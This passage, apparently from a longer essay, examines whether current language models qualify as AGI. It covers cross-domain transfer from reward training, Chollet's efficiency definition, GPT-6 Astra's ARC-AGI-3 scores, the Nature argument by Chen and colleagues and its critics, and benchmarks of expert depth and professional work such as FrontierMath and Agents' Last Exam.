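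Their comparison of finished models is more striking. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a mathematics-focused model with 32 billion parameters, scored 47.5% on AIME 2024, while their own model of the same size, trained on all six domains, scored 34.9%. On zebra puzzles, in which a solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house, Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 0.5% and their model scored 45.2%. The scoring gives partial credit, so a score near zero may again mean that many answers were in the wrong form. Their model had also been trained on puzzles of this type.

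Training on harder problems can also reduce transfer. A 7-billion-parameter model that trained mostly on difficult mathematics problems scored 5.9 points higher on AIME than one that trained on a mixture of difficulties, but 9.2 points lower on a set of short programming tasks.

When Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained a model on all 18,000 problems together, it did about as well in each domain as the specialised copies, and sometimes better. Developers can therefore get breadth by including every domain in the training, which makes high marks in ten subjects weaker evidence of how a model would do in an eleventh.

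### Choosing between strategies

Cheng, Huang and colleagues offer an explanation of why the same training helps in one place and hurts in another. They suppose that a model first picks a strategy for a problem and then carries it out, and that reward training mostly changes which strategies it picks. Let $F$ be the strategies that the training most favours for a new problem, and $V$ the strategies that would solve it. In the simplest version of their theory, training multiplies up the favoured strategies and eliminates the others, so that

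$$P_{\text{after}}(V) = \frac{P_{\text{before}}(F \cap V)}{P_{\text{before}}(F)}.$$

Suppose mathematics training changes how often a model chooses each strategy, but not how well it carries them out. Before training, the model uses algebra on 50% of attempts, works backwards from the answer on 30%, and tries every case on 20%. Training favours the first two, and afterwards the model uses algebra on 62.5% of attempts, works backwards on 37.5%, and never tries every case. On a new problem that can only be solved by working backwards, its chance of choosing the right strategy rises from 30% to 37.5%. On a problem that requires trying every case, the chance falls from 20% to zero.

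The theory relies on strong simplifications, such as assuming that training problems share no features, but it fits some of what happened to Qwen. On 240 questions with 16 attempts each, the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. Those strategies could be new, or the original model may have used them too rarely to show up.

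Mathematics training can also make rare successes much more common. On BoxNet, a reasoning task that the original Qwen almost always failed, training raised the share of problems solved on a single attempt from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. On AIME 2024, training also raised the single-attempt score, but it lowered the share solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 90% to 83%.

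Some reasoning transfers between subjects in these models, but with losses, and less than people who define general intelligence by breadth tend to assume. The evidence has two serious limits. The models are small (4 to 32 billion parameters), and larger ones may transfer more reasoning between subjects. There is also no comparison with people who trained on competition mathematics for months and then took zebra puzzle tests, so the experiments don't show that models transfer less than students do.

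### Chollet's argument about bought skill

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that test scores alone could never settle the question. A developer can raise a system's score on a known task by collecting more examples and training for longer, whether or not the system can do anything else. The score therefore measures skill, which Chollet distinguishes from intelligence. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets.

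Suppose two systems score 85% in geology, one after reading a textbook and the other after ten million practice questions. The first is much more likely to do well in the next subject. The ARC Prize Foundation accordingly defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

One objection to Chollet's view is that users rarely care how a system got its skills. A hospital that needs a program to read scans won't mind if it took ten million practice scans to train, since the developer pays for the training only once. A system trained to do every task that people value would be extremely useful, however inefficient its training. Chollet's view is more persuasive for tasks that nobody foresaw and for tasks that don't have ten million examples.

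Measuring what a system knows at the start is also difficult. A language model is trained on more text than any person could read, while a person has years of experience handling objects and a brain shaped by evolution. The ARC-AGI benchmarks are designed to avoid this problem by using puzzles that require only very basic knowledge, so that having read more gives little advantage.

### ARC-AGI-3

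The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out by experiment what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it. Before launch, the foundation tested the games on about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for puzzle skill, and people could solve every game. The benchmark also measures how many actions a player uses, because someone who understands a game needs fewer than someone who tries everything.

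When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper on it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context.

The difference comes from what the model can retain during a game. In the standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. The other harness also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations to fit the context window. Retention affects the score more than the amount of reasoning does. With its reasoning setting off, Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's preferred conditions, well above its best result in the standard ones.

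OpenAI had already shown in July that limited memory was lowering its scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. The company's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense the conversation. Some of the very low scores were therefore evidence of forgetting as much as of poor reasoning.

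This also makes one popular comparison misleading. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though Sol's score came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, still a very large improvement for one generation of models.

The choice between Astra's scores depends on the purpose. ARC Prize prefers the standard harness for comparing companies because it gives every model the same conditions, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. But people who play the games remember their earlier thinking and don't have to start each move from their notes, so 99.9% seems the more relevant figure for judging whether Astra can work out an unfamiliar game.

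Astra also learned quickly once a game had started. With the context features on and reasoning set to maximum, it used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who completed the level, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to continue to distinguish people from AI. Astra's notes recorded objects, rules and plans in a compact shorthand it made up for each game, which looks more like reasoning about a new problem than recalling an old one.

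These results are the best evidence so far that a language model can apply its reasoning to tasks outside the school syllabus, but Chollet's own argument still partly applies to them. The benchmark counts actions during the test, not practice before it. Some of the games are public, and a developer could train a model on those and on thousands of similar ones. The scored games would still be new in their details, but the model's general skill at exploring small puzzle worlds would come from that training. Without a record of Astra's training, an outsider can't tell how much of its efficiency came from such practice.

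ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most real situations lack. They are also short, so a system can master one without lasting memory, the ability on which GPT-5 scored zero.

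## The argument that breadth is already enough

Some researchers and executives think present systems already handle enough subjects to count as AGI. The most careful version of their argument appeared in Nature in February 2026. Its premises all sound reasonable, and critics who reject the conclusion disagree about which premise is false.

### Claims from 2023

A Microsoft team led by Sébastien Bubeck tested an early version of GPT-4 and published the results in 2023 as "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), critics largely agreed with the team about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

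Later that year, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, made a bolder claim. Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google and Norvig a computer scientist at Stanford. They thought that models such as ChatGPT had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, and named five respects in which the models were general:

- Topics: they learn from text on any subject that people have written about online.
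- Tasks: they answer questions, summarise, translate and write stories without separate training for each.
- Modalities: the popular models handle text and images, and some systems add audio, video or a robot's sensors.
- Languages: they converse in dozens of languages, and translate between some pairs for which they never saw an example translation.
- Instructability: they can take on a new task from a description or a few examples in the prompt.

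The argument depends most on the models' ability to follow instructions. By this account, a program trained on twenty tasks is still narrow because engineers chose all twenty in advance, while a model that follows instructions can attempt a task its designers never thought of. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compare such models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but could run many kinds of program. Later computers were faster and more reliable, but not more general.

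The comparison with ENIAC supports the argument less than it seems to. Computer scientists have a mathematical definition of a general-purpose computer, so they can say exactly what ENIAC had that its predecessors lacked, but nobody has an equally exact definition of general intelligence.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig don't rely on professional exams, because developers often tune a model to the kinds of question on the test. They concede that the models of 2023 could pass the qualifying exams for lawyers and doctors without being qualified to do those jobs. But they reject any demand that an AGI be built in a particular way. They think a good test should be sufficient, and if it isn't, people should fix the test.

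In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023), Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis accuse people who make this argument of lowering the bar. They say that even Shane Legg, who had suggested the term AGI, agreed. The models of the time couldn't multiply five-digit numbers or reliably follow the rules of chess, and they made up facts when asked for a biography. Nobody outside OpenAI knew how many law exams GPT-4 had trained on. Marcus and Davis add that something can have many uses without being intelligent. Graphics chips, for example, were developed for video games but also turned out to be good for mining cryptocurrency.

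Some of these failures didn't last. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics in 2025 under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, but it still earned none of the four points for avoiding made-up answers. A list of things models can't do is weak evidence against AGI unless there is reason to expect the failures to persist.

### The argument in Nature

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, conclude that it does. The four academics come from philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science. Their argument has roughly this form:

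1. Individual people have general intelligence.
2. General intelligence means competence in many domains, with strong performance within them. It doesn't require perfection, mastery of every domain, a humanlike mechanism or superhuman ability.
3. People attribute general intelligence to one another on the basis of behaviour.
4. The same behaviour should count equally when a machine produces it.
5. Current language models behave at least as impressively as the people whom everyone credits with general intelligence.

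Therefore current language models have general intelligence.

The second premise removes several popular requirements for general intelligence. In a University of California article about the argument, Johnson quotes Chen as saying that people often confuse general intelligence with superintelligence. No individual knows everything or can solve every problem. A physicist who can't read music is still generally intelligent, so a comparable gap alone shouldn't disqualify a language model.

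For the third premise, Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as writing that "no single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates". They think any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but that people can recognise clear cases without one, such as that humans have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't.

They sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest, which they call Turing-test level, includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning, though people don't need an olympiad medal to be considered intelligent. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They say current models meet the first two tiers and very few people meet the third.

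Unlike the exam definitions, Chen and colleagues' argument has no fixed list of domains and no pass mark. This avoids disputes about whether geography, for example, should be on the list, but it also makes it hard to say what result would have counted against their argument.

They also speak of current models as a group. GPT-4.5 produced the Turing test result that Johnson cites, but other models reached gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad. Evidence that one system has general intelligence must all come from that system, as both Metaculus questions require.

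### How much a general system may lack

Chen and colleagues answer a series of objections about things that language models lack or do badly. To the objection that models make up facts, they reply that people are intelligent even though they have false memories and cognitive biases and often state falsehoods confidently. In the comments on Daily Nous, the philosopher Elisa Freschi objects that the two kinds of error have different causes. She says that a model picks the wrong statistical association, so it can make mistakes that no person would. Another commenter adds that a philosophy professor can usually tell you where her knowledge is thin, while a model's errors are unpredictable.

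The reply shows that errors alone aren't enough to rule out general intelligence. It is weaker if the errors are strange enough to suggest that the model never understood the subject. A student who misremembers the date of a battle may still know the war well, but one who places the battle after the treaty that ended the war probably doesn't.

Critics also point out that children learn from far less data than language models do. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year. This is a good reply if intelligence means performance, but it doesn't work against Chollet, who would say that the faster learner is more intelligent.

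On whether intelligence requires a body, they note that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis didn't diminish his intelligence. Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, finds this inconsistent with their starting definition, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". That definition already takes human abilities as the standard, so they can't dismiss a demand for one of those abilities as bias towards humans. They could reply that controlling a body isn't a cognitive task, or that "almost all" leaves room for an exception.

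They treat the lack of independent goals similarly. They imagine an Oracle of Delphi that answers every question accurately but only when asked, and they would still call it intelligent. Will Conner replies that general intelligence may well require a system to carry knowledge across domains, form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. The oracle example mostly restates the disagreement, since anyone who accepts Conner's requirement will call the oracle knowledgeable but not generally intelligent.

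Each exception is easier to accept alone than together with the others. A system without a body could be generally intelligent, and perhaps so could one without its own goals or one that learns slowly. A system that has all three limitations and also forgets everything between conversations is further from doing "almost all" of what people do. Chen and colleagues don't say how many exceptions are too many, because they think exact thresholds are arbitrary.

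GPT-5 scored zero on memory under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. David Duffy, also commenting on Daily Nous, compares language models to people with neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which damages memory. He doesn't think these conditions stop a person from being generally intelligent. That seems right, and it favours Chen and colleagues' view over a definition that requires full marks for memory.

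But someone who can't form new memories also can't hold most jobs or manage a long project, which is much of what people have in mind when they ask about AGI. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The difference matters because the amnesiac may have general intelligence in the ordinary sense, but a machine with his abilities would disappoint anyone who expected AGI to run a company.

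### New problems

Another common objection is that language models are "stochastic parrots" that recombine patterns from their training data without understanding them, and so must fail on truly new problems. If "truly new" means requiring a revolutionary discovery, the objection would disqualify nearly everyone, since few humans ever make one. If it means ordinary problems that nobody has set before, we can test whether models fail on them.

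In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accept that models have correctly solved some open problems in mathematics, but they think Chen and colleagues confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. New Savanna's *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026) reports Capraro's summary of the mistake. Capraro says that people who announce AGI have replaced an older standard of robustness, generalisation and reliability with benchmark scores, treat those scores as evidence of coping with novelty, and ignore that quite different processes can produce the same output.

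The historical claim in the first part is doubtful, since Gubrud's 1997 definition was about replacing people in industrial and military work. But a system that replaced people would need to be reliable, so the complaint holds even if the historical claim is wrong.

Several contributors to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion among philosophers and others, put the objection in statistical terms, arguing that language models can interpolate between examples they have seen but can't extrapolate beyond them. One contributor answers that this distinction is very hard to apply. If people differ only in height and age, a new person will usually fall somewhere among those already measured. With thousands of features, almost every new case lies outside the range of earlier ones in some respect, so nearly everything a model does with a new input counts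 as extrapolation. Nobody can describe the distribution of a large part of the internet well enough to settle the matter.

Actual discoveries are better evidence. The same discussion quotes a paper from early 2026 on AI-assisted solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The researchers found that several supposedly new solutions were already in the literature, and thought the right expert could easily have solved any of the rest. They described the successes as low-hanging fruit.

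By September OpenAI had disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that an unreleased internal model had produced the proof, which still needed independent scrutiny. If the proof is correct, it will be very hard to argue that language models only repeat what they have read. But a new result in mathematics, where a computer can check each step, wouldn't show that models cope equally well with new situations in other subjects.

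Brian Leiter, the law professor who runs the blog, gives law as an example. He says researchers have found that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. He thinks this is because models learn from judges' written opinions, which leave out some of the real reasons for a decision. So a model can learn everything written about a subject and still lack what people learn from practice.

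### Whether the same behaviour is the same evidence

The philosopher Tim Maudlin attacks the fourth premise. He starts with an enormous look-up table, much like Block's Blockhead. He thinks it doesn't matter that the table wouldn't fit in the universe, because the example is only meant to show that something could produce good output without being intelligent.

His second point is more useful. In a comment on Daily Nous, he says people should use everything they know about where the behaviour came from. A shopper can recognise a real apple at a glance, but she should look more closely if she learns that a factory has spent years making convincing fakes. The usual signs are now less informative, so her extra scrutiny isn't bias against the factory's apples.

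Bayes' theorem makes this precise. Let $I$ mean that a candidate has general intelligence and $B$ that it passes a test. Then

$$\frac{P(I \mid B)}{P(\text{not } I \mid B)} = \frac{P(B \mid I)}{P(B \mid \text{not } I)} \times \frac{P(I)}{P(\text{not } I)}.$$

Suppose a generally intelligent candidate has an 80% chance of passing a set of hard physics problems. A person without general intelligence might have a 1% chance, perhaps by cheating, so a pass multiplies by 80 the odds that the person is generally intelligent. A model without general intelligence might have a 40% chance if it had absorbed thousands of similar problems, so equally good answers from a model would only double the odds.

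Chen and colleagues can answer that the evidence accumulates. Ten independent tests that each double the odds would multiply them by 1,024. But the tests aren't independent if training on similar questions explains all ten passes. Results on deliberately unfamiliar tasks, such as the ARC-AGI-3 games, are stronger evidence because a system without general ability is less likely to succeed on them.

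When another commenter asked Maudlin whether any performance would persuade him, he answered that output alone never could. He doesn't rule out other kinds of evidence, and researchers can examine the inside of a model much more easily than a person's brain. A contributor to Leiter Reports points to studies that have traced how circuits in language models pick up new patterns from a prompt. Such evidence could show that a model isn't a look-up table, which an exam can't fully establish.

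In *AI and the human mind*, a letter in Nature, Vannacci (2026) also rejects the comparison between people and models. Chen and colleagues treat both as black boxes and judge them by their outputs. Vannacci replies that only the human mind is a black box. Nobody fully understands how it produces behaviour, and the concept of intelligence came from it. Engineers built language models and know that they work by statistically predicting the next token (a word or part of one). He thinks this explains the models' behaviour without intelligence, so establishing AGI would require finding behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain.

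This standard is too strict. Every machine does what its mechanism makes it do, so no machine could ever pass, even though Vannacci says that AGI is possible in principle. People would also fail if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, and it would be strange to conclude that they had stopped being intelligent. Next-token prediction also explains less than he suggests, because it describes how developers train a model but not what the trained model does internally when it finds a proof. Leon Bergen, one of the four, says that researchers lack a detailed account of how these abilities emerged.

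Some critics don't think behaviour is the right kind of evidence for intelligence. Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* traces the argument in Nature to functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role, regardless of what the system is made of or what it feels like to be that system. The article instead describes intelligence as an inner state that makes discernment possible. Someone who holds this view could accept every test result and still deny that the model is intelligent. The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, by contrast, wrote on Leiter Reports that models had reached human-level intelligence more than two years earlier. More test results can show what the models are able to do, but they won't resolve this disagreement.

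### Whether people are general

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, reject the first premise in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that evolution made people good at what their survival required, such as moving around and planning, and that people feel general only because they can't perceive what they can't do.

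Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best human chess player ever. An ordinary modern chess program beats him easily, and writing one isn't especially difficult. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that people in general are bad at it.

Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every computable environment. They say that a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

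Human intelligence is not general across all possible problems, but hardly anyone uses "general" in that sense. Magnus Carlsen's losses to computers show that his chess is far from perfect, which is a limit on the depth of one skill rather than on the breadth of his abilities. He can also cook, read a contract and learn a new language, none of which a chess program can do.

Chen and colleagues anticipated this kind of objection and set it aside as too disconnected from most discussion of AI. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran isn't sure they should have. He points out on Daily Nous that Turing had a clear idea of a universal computing machine, but that it isn't obvious he would have applied the same idea to intelligence. If Easwaran's doubt is justified, Chen and colleagues can still drop the word "general" from their conclusion and say that language models' competence is about as broad as people's.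 That is a more modest claim, but most definitions of AGI amount to the same thing.

Goldfeder and colleagues would prefer the field to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that can learn to beat people at anything important people do and can also do useful things people can't. They expect specialised systems to win because resources are limited, and they cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no learning method is best for every problem. But the theorem concerns all possible problems, most of which nobody would want to solve, so it doesn't prevent one system from doing well on all the subjects in a school. For example, the model that Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained on all six domains roughly matched the specialised copies.

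### Announcements from Nvidia and OpenAI

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced AGI twice in 2026, first in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. His working definition, which R&D World calls modest, required an AI agent to create an app that goes viral and is briefly worth a billion dollars before it "kind of dies away". Huang put the chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero.

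This definition has little to do with breadth. A system that succeeded once at one kind of project would meet it, even if it failed every school exam. A system could also meet it by luck, since a billion-dollar fad depends on what millions of people happen to like that month.

His second announcement came after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' after OpenAI unveils GPT-6*, reports that OpenAI had trained the model on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, with 400,000 more on the way. TechSpot's headline, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, points out his financial interest in the claim. He could still be right, but his word alone is poor evidence.

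Greg Brockman of OpenAI was more tentative than his phrase "the AGI era" suggests. The AGI Society quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He thought people might look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, possibly with Astra. According to Khaama Press' *Nvidia Chief*, he also said at the press briefing that users should decide for themselves whether Astra meets the definition, though he didn't tell them which definition to use.

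### Naming the criterion first

The AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal, responded a week after Astra's release. It found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had already proposed. These include Turing's imitation game, the Robot Student Test, ten tasks chosen by Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, and Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine has to make a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

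Which results matter depends on the criterion. Astra's 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, as reported by OpenAI, is impressive evidence of mathematical ability, but it doesn't show whether Astra can make coffee. Nils Nilsson, another AI researcher, proposed that a system with human-level intelligence should be able to do the tasks that people get paid for. Astra's scores of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench, also reported by OpenAI, are more relevant to his test, and they leave much more room for doubt than the mathematics score.

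Checking a system against a criterion can also show that nobody has run the test on it. The AGI Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which requires a system to create something that its designers can't explain from its design. Astra would very probably do at least as well in conversation as GPT-4.5, but that is an inference.

The proposed Navier–Stokes proof became public within days of Huang's and Brockman's statements, but a stronger internal model produced it, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it. The proof is therefore evidence that OpenAI has very capable systems, and weaker evidence that Astra is one of them.

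A list of tests doesn't settle which test to use, however, and someone who wants to announce AGI can pick a favourable one. To address this, Aguilera Briones proposed in June 2026 that before judging a claim that AGI has arrived, people should score the definition behind it on five criteria that measure how well it could serve as a public standard. They would also record who wrote the definition, who profits from a particular verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can verify it, and who may change the rules.

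He tried the procedure on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The verdict depended on what each kind of definition measures:

| What the definition measures | Are current systems AGI? |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes |
| Level on a scale of capabilities | No |
| Profile of mental abilities | No |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | No |
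| Replacement of human labour | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Nothing, because AGI has no yes-or-no answer | No verdict |

The claim is less demanding than its mention of a well-educated adult makes it sound. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same reference group but require a system to match that adult in all ten abilities, while the claim requires only "many" tasks. GPT-5 beats most educated adults on many tasks but falls far short of matching them in all ten abilities. Chen and colleagues ask for "almost all" cognitive tasks, which is stricter than "many", but their argument has the same weakness if they excuse each missing ability separately.

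The table is somewhat out of date because Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025, when the best competition entry solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI puzzles. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 could change the verdict on learning new skills, though probably not the one on mental abilities, which depends heavily on lasting memory. Aguilera Briones also chose the definitions and scored them himself, so nobody knows whether a second person would reach the same verdicts.

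Even so, one immediate use of the procedure is to filter out statements that use the term AGI without any measurable content. Aguilera Briones doesn't score these statements, and Brockman's "AGI era" is one of them.

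## Depth on expert problems and whole jobs

Someone can agree that language models handle as many subjects as an educated adult and still deny that they are AGI, because they handle those subjects badly. Marcus makes this objection in an essay from the time of OpenAI's o3 model and proposes calling language models "broad, shallow intelligence". He judges them by a definition of AGI that he wrote in 2022 after consulting Goertzel and Legg. It requires flexibility, generality, and "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence".

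His objection combines several claims that could be true or false independently. On depth, he argues that models produce the right kind of language for a problem without understanding what the words mean. On robustness, he argues that a small change to a familiar puzzle can make them fail, and on reliability, that users never know whether the next answer will be correct or ludicrous. He also thinks models lack resourcefulness, because they fail to check their facts or notice when an answer makes no sense. Depth doesn't guarantee reliability, since a lawyer who writes brilliant briefs may still miss one deadline in five, and a shallow tool like a pocket calculator can be reliable.

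"Depth" is ambiguous too. An architect might have depth because she can solve structural problems that her colleagues can't, because she can take a house from the first sketch to drawings a builder can use, or because she understands why buildings stand up. People who can solve harder problems usually also do more complete work and understand the concepts better, which is partly why exams are useful for hiring, but a machine can have one of these strengths without the others.

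Marcus mostly uses "depth" to mean the grasp of concepts. He wants a system to solve a river-crossing puzzle by reasoning about boats, rivers and people rather than by analogy with similar puzzles in its training data. He quotes the AI researcher Abhijit Mahabal, who suspects that models sometimes sound deep because they repeat someone's deep analysis from the internet.

### Grading depth by percentile

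The Google DeepMind scale in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades depth separately from breadth. For depth, a system is Emerging if it equals or slightly beats an unskilled person, Competent if it reaches the 50th percentile of adults with the relevant skill, Expert at the 90th, Exceptional at the 99th, and Superhuman if it outperforms everyone.

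Each level has a narrow and a general version. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is Superhuman but narrow. In September 2023, ChatGPT was Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most other tasks, so Morris and colleagues classed it as Emerging AGI.

A general system's level is the highest one that it reaches on a large enough share of tasks. Let $T$ be the list of cognitive tasks, $r_t$ the system's percentile on task $t$, $q_n$ the percentile needed for level $n$, and $\theta$ the required share. Above the Emerging level, the system's level is then

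$$L = \max\left\{\, n : \frac{\left|\{t \in T : r_t \ge q_n\}\right|}{|T|} \ge \theta \right\}.$$

Morris and colleagues leave both $T$ and $\theta$ open. They expect $\theta$ to be very high but below 100%, since individual people aren't consistent across all tasks either.

The same system can receive different ratings depending on $\theta$, the share of tasks on which it must reach a given percentile, and on which tasks are tested. A hypothetical system might reach the 95th percentile on ten school-type tasks, such as answering chemistry questions, the 60th on six office tasks, and only the 30th on four others, including learning a new skill and knowing when to ask for help. If $\theta$ is 80%, the system is a Competent AGI, because it reaches the 50th percentile on 16 of the 20 tasks. If $\theta$ is 90%, it is only Emerging. An examiner who tested only the ten school-type tasks would call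 it an Expert AGI.

School marks also compare candidates with the wrong group. A 5 in AP Biology puts a candidate in roughly the top 15% of the students who took the exam. For most biological work, the skilled adults are biologists, and the exam doesn't show where a candidate would rank among them.

Morris and colleagues agree with Marcus that breadth isn't enough. They answer Agüera y Arcas and Norvig that a model whose code and mathematics aren't reliably correct may be general but doesn't yet perform well enough. However, they grade only what a system can do, not how it does it, so their scale doesn't measure whether it grasps concepts. Marcus could accept this and still object, because he also predicts that AI will become reliable only when it has deep understanding. If models without such understanding became as reliable as people, he would be wrong about something that matters for every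 definition of AGI.

### Problems that are hard for experts

FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, has 50 research-level problems. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

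The two scores come from different versions of the benchmark. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected set of 43 problems, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, which shows how hard it is to write and mark questions at this level. But faulty problems can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original 50 had been impossible to get right, 29 sound problems would have remained, and the best model at launch solved only two or three.

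Language models are therefore no longer limited to easy problems, at least in mathematics. The result also counts against Mahabal's explanation, because a model presumably has no published analysis of a new research problem to repeat. It is weaker evidence that the model grasps the concepts as a mathematician does, since the score depends on the final answers.

Humanity's Last Exam covers many more subjects. The AGI Society lists Astra's score with tools as 57.2%, 40 points below its score in mathematics. Faulty questions may explain some of this gap, but mathematics also suits training with rewards because a computer can often check the answers. Even so, 57.2% is probably more than any individual could score without help, since nobody is a specialist in so many fields.

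### Work that somebody can use

Some newer benchmarks require a finished piece of work. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) has more than 1,000 tasks from 55 fields, written with over 250 industry experts. Its developers argue that AI's strong benchmark results haven't led to much valuable use in many professions, largely because the usual benchmarks don't measure sustained work. In one task, an agent (a model that can operate software by itself) has to lay out a circuit board from a schematic. In another, it has to find out why a company's payment system is failing.

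In June 2026, the average pass rate on the hardest tier was below 1%. Results on a later public set of 122 tasks are much better, but they aren't directly comparable because this set isn't limited to the hardest tier and the June figure is an average over many systems. *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, from Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark, gives two results for each system as of late November. The pass rate counts only tasks the agent fully completed, while the score includes partial credit. The last column below is calculated from the other two, assuming every passed task earned full marks.

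| System | Pass rate | Score | Average score on tasks not passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% | 77.4% | 58% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 43.4% | 74.4% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 71.6% | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6% | 73.1% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | 48.4% | 26% |

Astra completed 52 tasks and earned an average of 53% of the marks on the other 70. Its overall score of 73% would be respectable on a school exam, but a circuit board that is 53% right doesn't work. Newer models complete more tasks and come closer on the rest. The older GPT-5.6 Sol earned about a quarter of the marks on the tasks it failed. The top four systems are within four tasks of one another, which is too small a difference to rank them.

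The same difference probably affects scores on *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a computer-use benchmark in which agents have to carry information between applications, files and earlier records to complete a final product. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes a task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. The best result that Snorkel AI lists when counting only entirely correct workflows is 44.3%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's 72.6% probably includes partial credit.

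Depth also varies with the kind of work. Snorkel AI reports that Astra leads on two other benchmarks, scoring 68.1% on scientific workflows taken from researchers' own work and 15.8% on building financial models in spreadsheets.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compare three more benchmarks of paid work:

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
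|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of work | Mostly research and writing, from 44 occupations | Investment banking, consulting, corporate law | Mostly design, video, audio and other multimedia |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Materials | Only what the task needs | Much more than the task needs | Only what the task needs |
| Who judges | Experts, against a person's work | An AI model, against a checklist | Experts, against a person's work |
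| Best score in February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

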